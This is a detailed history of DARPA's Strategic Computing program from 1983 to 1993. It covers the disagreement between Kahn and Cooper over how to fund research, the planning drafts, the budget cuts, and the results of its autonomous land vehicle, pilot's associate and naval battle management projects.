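# DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993: who ran it and why it ended

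## What Strategic Computing was, and how Kahn, Cooper and Conway set it up

Strategic Computing was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers able to see, understand speech, reason and plan well enough to do military work. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it, on top of its normal computer research budget. The money went to faster chips, new computer designs, artificial intelligence (AI) software and a handful of showpiece military systems. The program produced some useful technology but not the machine intelligence DARPA had promised. By the early 1990s, DARPA's managers had turned what was left into a program for very fast computers, mainly for science.

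The Eisenhower administration created DARPA, an agency of the Department of Defense, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA pays universities and companies for research that the armed services would not start themselves. In 1981 it had 147 employees and a budget of $576 million. About half the employees were program managers, who choose, fund and oversee the projects in one field, and each controlled nearly $8 million a year on average. The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which opened in 1962, handled its computer research. IPTO had paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and for a large share of American AI research, much of it at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

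Most of the hopes for Strategic Computing rested on two technologies, expert systems and parallel computers. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying many hand-written if-then rules; a large one in 1983 had about 2,000 rules. A parallel computer has many processors working on parts of a problem at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer of the period used a single processor for every step. AI researchers complained that their programs needed far more computing power than they could get, and parallel machines looked like the cheapest way to supply it.

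The fullest account of the program is *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Roland and Shiman. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. The office director who cancelled the contract reasoned that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. Roland and Shiman saw more of DARPA's records than an outsider could have, though fewer than DARPA had promised. Most of the dates below come from their chronology.

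| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Cooper | Director of DARPA | July 1981 – July 1985 |
| Robert Kahn | Director of IPTO | August 1979 – September 1985 |
| Lynn Conway | Assistant Director for Strategic Computing | Joined DARPA August 1983, left 1985 |
| Saul Amarel | Director of IPTO, then of its successor, the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) | September 1985 – November 1987 |
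| Jack Schwartz | Director of ISTO | November 1987 – September 1989 |
| Barry Boehm | Director of ISTO, then of the Software and Intelligent Systems Technology Office | November 1989 – August 1992 |
| Stephen Squires | Program manager for computer designs; acting director of ISTO; director of the Computer Systems Technology Office | Acting September – November 1989; director June 1991 – September 1993 |

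### Why the early 1980s looked like the moment

Money for AI research was tight in the 1970s. In 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Defense Department from research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department continued to favor research with military uses. Then George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, began asking researchers to state milestones and a measure of success for every project. He sharply cut funding for speech research when the researchers missed their targets. At the start of the decade about 60 percent of IPTO's money had gone to basic research and 40 percent to applied research; under Heilmeier those proportions roughly reversed. Kahn took over IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had recovered to $82 million.

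Kahn wanted much more, because he thought three fields were ready at once. Engineers could now put tens of thousands of transistors on a chip. Several groups had designed parallel computers that nobody had yet built. AI programs that had been too slow to be useful might work on such machines. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, describes the same three developments and also credits Kahn with the idea of one large program to join them. Roland and Shiman point out that Kahn missed the personal computer, whose makers would soon be spending far more on research than DARPA could.

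Politics also helped the program. The Reagan administration was raising defense spending faster than any peacetime government before it, and Cooper sat on the board that divided up the money. In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year government program to build intelligent computers. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for memory chips, and many Americans expected the same to happen with computers.

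### Two cases for the same money

Kahn was an electrical engineer who had helped design the ARPANET and, with Vinton Cerf, the internet's protocols. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Kahn* (2006), he recalled coming to DARPA in 1972 to run an automated manufacturing program, supposedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and learning within a month or two that Congress had killed it.

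He now wanted money for the technology base, the general research on chips, computer designs and AI that serves no single military use. He argued that nobody can predict when a discovery will come, and liked to say that DARPA might as well have asked Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Some lines of research would lead to machine intelligence and others would fail, and no one could tell which beforehand. He therefore thought a manager should back several good groups and move the money as results came in. If the manager fixed the end product at the start, researchers would keep to that one line and miss better ones. Funding research in the expectation that uses will follow is called technology push. The ARPANET was a good precedent. IPTO built it so that researchers could share distant computers, without any request from the military services. It caught on because people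 wanted to email each other, and the services adopted it afterwards.

Cooper was also an electrical engineer, but he had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the engineering side of a satellite company. His argument started with the people who would pay, Congress and the military services. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (1993), he recalled that DARPA had asked for more basic research money two years in a row, and that Congress had returned the figure to its previous level both times. The services were also hard to persuade, because an officer in charge of a new aircraft or ship risks his career if an untried technology fails, so he chooses an old one. Cooper thought that to change the officer's mind, somebody had to assemble the new technologies into a working system and show it to him, at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The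 time to do this was while a new weapon was still being planned. The Air Force was then planning the F-22, a fast single-seat fighter with more sensors than one pilot could easily watch, so a computer assistant for the pilot was an obvious thing to offer. In this approach, called technology pull, an agency sets a demanding use with deadlines and expects it to drive the research.

Roland and Shiman present the disagreement as a clash between two incompatible ideas of research. Cooper's interview suggests the difference was smaller. He said that Congress would not raise the basic research budget, so he decided to build a large, highly visible program in the applied budget and "skim off" part of it for basic research. He had in mind about $100 million, with $30 or $40 million going to the universities. He told the researchers this, and they accepted the money even though they disliked the specific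 objectives.

So the applications were partly a way of getting Kahn's research past Congress, but they also had a military purpose. Cooper judged success by the number of trained graduates and by whether the ideas got into military systems. In the same interview, he complained that he had "demanded" military projects from Kahn and never got them. Kahn's drafts show that this complaint, made ten years later, was overstated.

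### Three drafts and a pyramid

Kahn finished the first draft in September 1982. It described a six-year program costing between $648 million and $730 million, with yearly spending reaching $225 million in fiscal 1988. Kahn justified the spending mainly by pointing to Japan. He listed sixteen AI topics, sorted by how soon they would be ready, and called them "generic applications", meaning general software for tasks such as understanding speech or interpreting images, which others could later adapt to particular jobs. He expected military systems to come mostly in a follow-on program, with one or two at most getting properly under way within the six years.

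Cooper presented the idea to some members of Congress and their staffs, who liked it but warned him that he would need a harder-hitting proposal, so he sent Kahn back to write one. The draft of May 1983, *Strategic Computing and Survivability*, gave Cooper much of what he wanted. The program now lasted ten years in two phases, and Kahn set numerical targets for chips, computers and software. He also named three military systems: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. But he put these off until the second phase, and he gave applications $130.5 million, or 19 percent, of the $689 million for the first phase.

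The May draft also contained the diagram that people came to associate with the program. It showed research as layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by new computers built from them, AI software to run on those computers, and military applications. Kahn put what he considered the real goals at the top, a new class of intelligent computers and a strong technology base in industry. Progress was supposed to move up from the bottom layer. The facing page showed a schedule instead, with work moving from left to right through tests and demonstrations to delivery, so readers could choose which picture of the program to believe.

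Cooper still thought that Kahn could not sell the plan. In the late summer of 1983 Kahn went into the hospital for an operation, and Cooper gave the job to Lynn Conway, who had just arrived from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Conway was known for making chip design teachable. She and Carver Mead of Caltech had reduced it to simple rules and written the standard textbook, and she had set up a service that let students send in designs over a network and get working chips back. She took a group mostly from IPTO to the offices of BDM, a contractor in McLean, Virginia, and started the plan over. When Kahn returned, he found the new text "punchy" and "inflammatory". Cooper liked it but wanted dates. Kahn collected these from specialists around the country, on condition that the plan would carry no author's name.

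The result was DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983. It kept the earlier layers and added one at the bottom for shared infrastructure, such as networks and chip-making services. It cut the AI topics from twelve in May to four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. The program now put three applications first: an autonomous land vehicle, a pilot's associate and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier group. Kahn had reasoned from the bottom of the pyramid up, but the new plan started with the applications and worked down to the technology they required. DARPA wrote that the applications would "pull" the creation of the technology base. For example, a vehicle that had to find its own way would need a vision program of a certain quality, which would need a computer of a certain speed, which would need chips of a certain kind.

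The budget tells a different story. For fiscal 1984 to 1986 DARPA planned to spend $295 million:

| Planned spending ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Program support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

Applications account for 16 percent of the three-year total and the technology base for 54 percent. Kahn had given applications a slightly larger share in May. DARPA expected spending on applications to climb rapidly in the late 1980s, but in the opening years the money Cooper had argued for went mainly to Kahn's program, much as Cooper later said he had intended.

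In *Lynn Conway's Biographical Sketch* (2000), Conway describes herself as planning leader and editor of the Strategic Computing plan. *Lynn Conway*, a profile from NCWIT, an American organization for women in computing, credits her with the program's "meta-architecture". The drafts support the first description better. Kahn's May version already had the layers, the three ripe fields and two of the three applications. Conway's team narrowed the list, moved the military uses to the front and reversed the plan's logic, and Congress funded that version.

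Reversing the logic created a problem that the written plans did not solve. An engineer designing a robot vehicle in 1984 would have to choose a computer for it. He could wait for the program's new parallel machine, which might arrive late or not at all, or buy an existing computer, in which case his vehicle would create no demand for new technology. A July revision of Kahn's draft had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which cannot be reliably scheduled. In October, DARPA proposed to "interlock" the timetables of the different layers, so that each new capability would be ready when an application needed it, and to keep everyone in touch through working groups and electronic mail. As Roland and Shiman object, this did not explain how an application's needs would reach the people designing chips, or how a laboratory result would get into a vehicle already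 under construction.

### Selling it

University researchers were the easiest to persuade because the money did not come out of anyone's existing grant. Computer companies were harder to persuade, and Cooper recalled in the Charles Babbage Institute interview that IBM and Cray, the leading maker of supercomputers, did not want the government influencing the direction of computer design. Kahn suggested concentrating on symbolic computing, which handles words and logical statements more than numbers. AI needed it, and the big companies cared less about that market. Cooper had reason to favor parallel machines, having backed an early one at Goddard. In the Pentagon, he had the support of his superior, Richard DeLauer, who was frustrated that so little new technology was reaching the forces.

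The threat of Japanese competition was the argument that worked in Congress. In their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whom IPTO had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, scolded Cooper for seeming indifferent to the threat and urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

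Cooper and Kahn did not believe in the Japanese threat. They had visited Japan and come home convinced that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper used the argument anyway. Roland and Shiman quote him as saying that he did so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and report his claim that he went to Japan specifically to collect material for it. He told the Babbage Institute that he made the same trips to learn what was worth funding. Both accounts may be true, but he was trying to win support for the program in 1983, and the first account was the more awkward one to admit.

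Some computer scientists objected to autonomous weapons or suspected that the program was a hidden part of Reagan's missile defense plan, but they had little effect. Congress approved the program in the defense appropriations act, which Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year and about $600 million over the first five, with the amounts for 1987 and 1988 to depend on progress. The $1 billion usually quoted is Roland and Shiman's figure for what DARPA actually spent over the ten years.

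### Running it

Kahn meant to run Strategic Computing as he ran everything else, from memory and in conversation. A colleague compared his style to handing you a brush, showing you the fence and painting one board. For new computer designs, he gave his staff a grid with types of machine along one side and sizes of award along the other: $50,000 to $100,000 to explore an idea, a few hundred thousand for a trial version, and over $1 million for a full machine. He did not tell them how to divide the money among the squares. This approach suited people who already shared his view of the field. Conway thought a program meant to join chips, computers, software and weapons needed an explicit process for joining them, and she believed DARPA had hired her to supply it.

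Kahn and Conway also disagreed about whom she worked for. DARPA had recruited her into IPTO, under Kahn. He thought his office ran the program with help from others, while Conway thought it belonged to the whole agency. In her sketch she writes that she reported to Cooper while producing the plan, and in practice she did, since Cooper had given her the job directly while Kahn was away. Her title, Assistant Director for Strategic Computing, could mean assistant to either man. Cooper let the ambiguity stand, and Kahn remembered him calling it "creative tension".

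Nearly everything published about the quarrel comes from Roland and Shiman. Conway does not mention it in her sketch, and Cooper, talking to the Babbage Institute, simply credited her and his aide Charles Buffalano with working out the military projects. But the reorganizations are documented, and they are hard to explain if the three were getting on.

In July 1984 Cooper moved Strategic Computing from IPTO to his own office. He also renamed it from an "Initiative" to a "Program", partly because "Initiative" suggested to Congress that there was new money and invited questions about results. Kahn remained head of IPTO but became only the technical director of Strategic Computing. Conway became DARPA's chief scientist, now clearly under Cooper. Cooper placed Buffalano between himself and Conway on the organization chart. Buffalano had worked for Cooper at Goddard and admired NASA's way of managing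 large projects, which IPTO's people did not. This arrangement lasted until November, when Cooper created an Engineering Applications Office under Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle, and moved Conway into it as assistant director for applications.

Even so, in 1984 DARPA divided Strategic Computing into twelve programs, let 39 research contracts and held monthly meetings where the managers reported to Cooper and one another. Seven of the twelve managers worked in IPTO, and the other five were spread over four other offices. IPTO had all the AI and computer design work but only one of the five application programs. This was close to the worst arrangement available for a plan in which applications were supposed to drive the development of the technology base. Roland and Shiman blame the feud for much of this, and the dates support their account, though Cooper had always wanted offices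 besides Kahn's to share the program.

Cooper, Kahn and Conway all left DARPA in 1985. Cooper left in July, at the end of the four years he had promised the agency. Kahn left in September, after 13 years there. Electronic Design reports that he founded a non-profit research organization, the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, soon afterwards. Conway became a professor and associate dean of engineering at the University of Michigan. Saul Amarel took over IPTO in September, eight years before the program ended.

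## What the land vehicle, the pilot's associate and battle management achieved

The three applications tested Cooper's idea of technology pull, which mostly failed. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle after less than four years, when it could drive along a road at a third of the top speed promised for open country. The pilot's associate worked in a simulator but never went into service. The Pacific Fleet did use its battle management system, which the builders had tested in a room near the fleet's headquarters.

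### The autonomous land vehicle

In 1983 DARPA promised a vehicle that would cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. Its planners estimated that the vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when suitable machines ran 30 to 40 million. The vehicle needed a computer at least 250 times faster than existing ones that would fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt. Kelly, the project's manager, asked vision researchers what they could deliver and by when, then raised their figures by about 20 percent to make the schedule harder. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that he thought was too easy and they thought was too hard.

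In August 1984 DARPA gave Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver, a 42-month contract for $10.6 million. The University of Maryland supplied the early vision software. Most of the vision researchers whose work the vehicle would later need got their contracts only in 1985, and a few in 1986, after work on the application had started. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the one already scheduled. Martin had no time to wait for new technology, so it bought an eight-wheeled chassis, an image processor and several small computers much like the personal computers of the time.

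The vehicle was a fiberglass box ten feet high, and it steered by repeating one cycle:

1. A color video camera took a picture of the road, and the image processor sharpened it.
2. Maryland's software traced the two edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle.
3. Another program compared this centerline with earlier ones. If it looked plausible, the program plotted a path along it. If not, the program built a substitute from stored data.
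4. A control program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position, which it got from a gyrocompass and odometers, and corrected the steering, engine and brakes.

The cycle was so slow that the vehicle sometimes drove past the stretch of road it had measured, and part of each path was a guess.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of nearly straight road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace. It drove 870 meters under visual control; the rules allowed it to drive up to a quarter of the distance without it. DARPA claimed that no autonomous vehicle had ever gone even a hundredth as fast. This can only be true of vehicles that find their own way by sight. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes a General Motors car that steered itself along electric wires on a test track in 1958.

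| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a nearly straight road for 1 km | 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Straights at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a T-junction, then back again | Passed, though the driving was often erratic |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country by a route the software chose from a map | Got around gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h on a road and avoid obstacles | 14 km/h on average; passed trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

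The main difficulty was seeing the road. Maryland's software looked for the boundary between pavement and dirt, but it could find the road one day and lose it the next. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the asphalt, trees cast shadows across it, and repair crews left patches. In the fall, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface.

No single method worked on every kind of road either. A camera image is flat, so the software has to assume something about the shape of the ground to place the road in three dimensions. Maryland's first method relied on the vanishing point, where the edges of a road seem to meet in the distance. It worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. The researchers replaced it with a method that assumed flat ground, which was fast but went wrong on hills. They then wrote one that allowed for hills but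 failed on curves. Their next version handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. A faster machine would have solved that problem, as Kahn and Cooper had expected, but Martin did not yet have one.

The demonstrations also left little time for research. Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. DARPA had meant for university researchers to try their programs on the vehicle, but it was seldom free. The researchers' software ran on the Unix operating system, which Martin's computers did not use, and Martin had no connection to the ARPANET until late 1987 at the earliest. Because a public failure would have embarrassed the whole program, Martin's engineers chose safe, narrow methods. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

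By 1987 Martin had taken a route planner and an obstacle detector from Carnegie Mellon, switched to Unix and installed Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed with Strategic Computing money. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle to make the first cross-country run by any autonomous vehicle on a route it had chosen itself.

The improvement came too late to save the project. On 6 November 1987, the day after the year's formal demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called the project "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin mostly looked for existing techniques to use. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a shared test bed, but few researchers came to use it. The project had already cost over $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million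 to $4 million a year. The army, which had never asked for a robot vehicle, did not want to pay. One officer complained that it was big, slow and white, and would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled new technology instead of driving its development. The evidence for 1985 and 1986 supports them, but it is weaker for 1987. Martin was finally running the program's own computer and university software that year, and DARPA stopped the work before anyone could find out how much they would improve the vehicle. Kanade was also not a neutral judge, because his university was building a rival vehicle.

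### Navlab and what grew from it

Carnegie Mellon had proposed its own vehicles in May 1985, with the support of Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI. The university offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million and up to three more for $265,000 each. Budget cuts left money for only one, Navlab, which was running by early 1986. The van carried its own computers and the graduate students who programmed them. No press had been invited to the early tests, so it did not matter that the van moved at only 10 centimeters a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin's vehicle in May 1985.

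Navlab outlived Martin's vehicle, but it proved Kahn only partly right. DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to combine the other research groups' software into a single vision system. The team found that this software was hard to integrate and often failed outdoors, so it wrote its own. Most of the vision research DARPA funded separately never went into a vehicle.

By 1995 Carnegie Mellon had built five Navlabs. The second used an army truck and, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, reached 88 km/h on ordinary roads and 28 km/h on rough ground. Even this later machine reached less than half the off-road speed DARPA had promised in 1983.

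The most influential result was ALVINN, a program that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon in 1989. It found the road using a neural network, software that learns from examples, instead of hand-written rules. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) calls it the first neural network to learn lane following from data, going directly from sensor input to steering. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a DARPA project of the early 2000s that took a similar approach. Strategic Computing's planners had given neural networks little weight, so little of the credit for ALVINN belongs to the plan or the land vehicle's milestones.

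DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a series of races. In the 2004 race, a Carnegie Mellon team went furthest, 7.4 miles through the desert. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, after the last race, and renamed it Waymo in 2016. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* treats Google's project as a legacy of the races, so the project is at most an indirect legacy of Strategic Computing. By 2025 Waymo was running a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities.

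### The pilot's associate

DARPA's 1983 plan vaguely described the pilot's associate as a system that would monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, revise the mission plan and take spoken orders. For the cockpit, DARPA set a target of recognizing 500 spoken words in a noisy place. Later studies divided the work among five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft systems, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot.

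The Air Force wanted the pilot's associate and largely ran the project from its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. According to the Good Science Project, an American group that studies research funding, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air-to-air version and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for an air-to-ground version. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. The army had never offered companies the prospect of a similar contract for a robot vehicle.

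In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It ran six times slower than real time, taking 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The team was not surprised, because it had not used the fastest machines available, and it expected parallel computers to make the system fast enough by about 1990. For a second demonstration in November 1989, Lockheed rewrote some of the programs in faster languages and moved some to faster machines.

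There is some evidence that the project's needs drove technology development. *The Pilot's Associate*, a technical paper on the project, lists among the project's aims providing a place to apply the program's speech and expert-system research. DARPA also agreed to pay Texas Instruments $6 million for a compact computer to run LISP, the main AI programming language, and the Good Science Project reports that DARPA had uses such as the cockpit in mind. But the team dealt with the speed problem mainly by waiting for computers that others were already developing.

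The pilot's associate probably never flew. After the 1988 demonstration the Air Force hoped to have a version ready for aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would miss that goal. Payne (1988), a Boeing engineer, also describes a demonstration of four of the program's expert systems, again with a flight simulator. The idea outlasted the project, and the army developed a Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, a paper on the helicopter system's cockpit displays, counts the Air Force work among the first large interfaces that adapted to their users.

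### Battle management

The 1983 plan called for a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group follow events, predict what an enemy might do and choose a response. The commander was to question it in ordinary English, and the target for speech recognition was a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office. The navy divided the work into two projects. Carnegie Mellon built a shipboard system to warn of threats to a carrier group and suggest countermeasures. The larger project, for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, was to include five expert systems for allocating ships, comparing forces, simulating campaigns, writing operations plans and weighing strategies.

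At Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test room near the operations center and gave it the same data as the headquarters. Experienced officers used each version and reported its problems, which the developers then fixed. The navy, not DARPA, decided what each system had to do.

FRESH, the system for allocating ships, got furthest. It monitored the readiness of the fleet and helped the staff decide which ships to send where. Development began in 1985 and cost about $10 million. The headquarters staff used FRESH for at least two years, and its developers reported that it helped them make faster and more accurate decisions. Roland and Shiman consider the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the original applications.

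FRESH also gave researchers a problem to work on. The Naval Ocean Systems Center designed a smaller, unclassified imitation of FRESH's database for developing speech recognition. This is close to what Cooper had meant by pull, and it required no public demonstration. But FRESH was not a general tool. In a master's thesis, Sherwood worked out which inputs and outputs the navy would need to change before the Atlantic Fleet could use it.

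The army also had a battle management project. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) lists it alongside the navy's but reports no results from it.

### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

People often defend DARPA's AI research by pointing to DART, a planning tool that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. DART checked whether the available transport could support a plan for moving troops and equipment. The best-known claim for it appears in the US Department of Commerce's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which said that DART had "reportedly" more than offset everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. The assessment did not name a source or give a figure for the savings. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) dropped the "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government spending on AI. Tate worked at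 the University of Edinburgh, which took part in the research program that DART came from.

To cover DARPA's spending on AI, the savings would have had to be at least about $610 million. That is the total for basic AI research and Strategic Computing from 1984 to 1988 alone, calculated from funding tables in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, from a National Research Council history of computing.

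BBN Systems and Technology, which helped build DART, claimed much less. It reported in *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) that DART helped to plan "portions" of the operation and cut the routine analysis of a plan from three days to one. The Commerce Department said DART scheduled all the people and supplies that went from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Fikes and Garvey report a bigger time saving, from four days to hours. DART was plainly useful, but there is no good reason to believe that it repaid 30 years of research.

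DART came out of a separate planning program, not Strategic Computing. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory started that program in January 1990, and Tate puts its funding at about $66 million through 1998. BBN and its partners installed DART at the US Transportation Command in August 1990 and then adapted it for the Gulf. Strategic Computing had paid for earlier planning research and employed some of the same contractors, so it may have helped indirectly.

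### Expert-system tools and speech recognition

All three applications needed expert systems. DARPA hoped to avoid building each one from scratch, so it paid two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general tools for making them. The target was an expert system with 30,000 rules, running on a computer that could apply 12,000 rules a second. Teknowledge's tool, ABE, arrived late and could not combine all the functions the company had promised, but engineers used it to model the pilot's associate and to build a prototype of the navy's system for comparing forces. IntelliCorp improved KEE, a product it already sold, but never finished a general tool. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in late 1987, told both companies to expect no further money for these tools once their contracts ended. By then Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, was describing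 the goal as 10,000 rules or more. The applications relied on software written for each job.

Speech recognition did much better. Researchers combined statistics on how likely a stretch of sound was to match each of 48 basic speech sounds with statistics on how likely one word was to follow another. The word statistics let a computer choose "right" over "write" after "turn". By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with over 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman report that by the end of the program researchers had met the target of recognizing 10,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker.

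DARPA had given the speech researchers firm numerical targets without making them build a showpiece. It also tested every group's system each year on the same material, so good methods spread quickly, although critics thought this discouraged unusual ones. Dragon Systems, one of the companies it funded, released a dictation program for personal computers in 1997 that recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* traces that software to work done at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975, as part of the speech research effort that DARPA ended under Heilmeier.

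## The cuts under Amarel and Schwartz, and the move to high-performance computing

Strategic Computing never got the money DARPA had planned for it in 1983. From 1985 to 1987 it received about 30 percent less than planned, and parallel computing lost more than AI did. Jack Schwartz then deliberately cut AI because he did not think more money would help it. Meanwhile, Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computing work, found new backers outside DARPA who wanted fast machines for science.

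### Amarel and the budget squeeze

Saul Amarel had done AI research at the electronics company RCA and then founded the computer science program at Rutgers University (Amarel, 1989, *Oral history interview with Saul Amarel*). He agreed with Cooper that applications could pull separate lines of research together. He took the job at IPTO after Buffalano promised him a $192 million budget.

Amarel found Strategic Computing spread over five offices with nobody formally in charge. Kelly's Engineering Applications Office was paying for its own vision research, and IPTO for its own vehicle, Navlab. In March 1986 he persuaded DARPA's new director, Robert Duncan, to merge the two offices into ISTO, which opened in early May and controlled about 75 percent of the Strategic Computing budget. Kelly became special assistant for the whole program, and no office could spend its share without his signature.

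Amarel also lowered the program's ambitions for AI. The 1983 planners had wanted general systems that engineers could adapt to many jobs. By 1986 Amarel thought this was unrealistic, since a vision system built to follow roads would probably be of little use on an assembly line. He favored systems designed for one task and encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on Navlab and stop trying to combine other groups' software. Navlab benefited, but Martin Marietta could expect less help with its own vehicle.

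Congress took $47.5 million from DARPA in late 1985. In December Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. For fiscal 1986, which had already begun, the law required cuts of $11.7 billion, half of them from defense. Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile defense program, so the rest of the Defense Department lost more. DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million in all, and the two offices that became ISTO absorbed 62 percent of that loss. Their combined budget fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July.

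| Fiscal year | Planned for Strategic Computing ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The deficit law explains only part of this. Much of the 1985 shortfall came from moving research on gallium arsenide chips to the missile defense program. The table also leaves out another $12 million of the program's money, which Congress reserved in 1986 for a computing center at Syracuse University. DARPA's leaders also had other priorities. James Tegnalia, who ran the agency until Duncan arrived and remained influential afterwards, preferred weapons to computers and held back money that Buffalano had promised. In 1987 DARPA spent $40 million on a program for tank armor and anti-tank weapons. It spent another $100 million, nearly as much as it spent on Strategic Computing, on an experimental aerospace plane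 that Duncan liked.

AI's share of the Strategic Computing budget held up fairly well in these years, falling from $21.5 million to $19.8 million during 1986 and rising to $22.9 million in 1987. The budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and then to $20.7 million. These hardware cuts hurt AI indirectly, because DARPA bought fewer of the new machines. Fewer researchers could write software for them, and the land vehicle and battle management projects did not get the parallel computers they expected. DARPA had also added four applications since 1983, for army battle management, radar images, reconnaissance photographs and self-guiding weapons, and these competed with the original three for a smaller budget.

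When Amarel returned to Rutgers in the fall of 1987, Strategic Computing was funding 153 projects at 91 institutions. Cooper had wanted the program to produce trained graduates, and in 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science.

### Schwartz and the case against AI

Schwartz was a mathematician at New York University who had designed programming languages and a parallel machine called the Ultracomputer. He had also served on Strategic Computing's advisory committee. Craig Fields, DARPA's chief scientist, recruited him while the agency was between directors. Schwartz took over ISTO in 1987. Popular accounts often say he took over IPTO, but ISTO had replaced it more than a year earlier.

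Schwartz thought DARPA overrated its own influence. An IBM official had told him that IBM spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with the Japanese in mainframe computers, so a government program was "a drop in the bucket". He compared DARPA to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles toward it regardless of the current. He would rather be a surfer, who looks for a good wave and lets it carry him. He called his policy "waiting for the wave", which meant that DARPA would fund fields that were already advancing.

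In his view, AI was not one of them. He believed machine intelligence was possible in principle, but computers were still too slow, and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. Researchers needed new ideas. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the 1983 plan to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help. This was an argument against Kahn as well as Cooper, because Kahn had expected faster machines and several well-funded groups to produce the ideas together.

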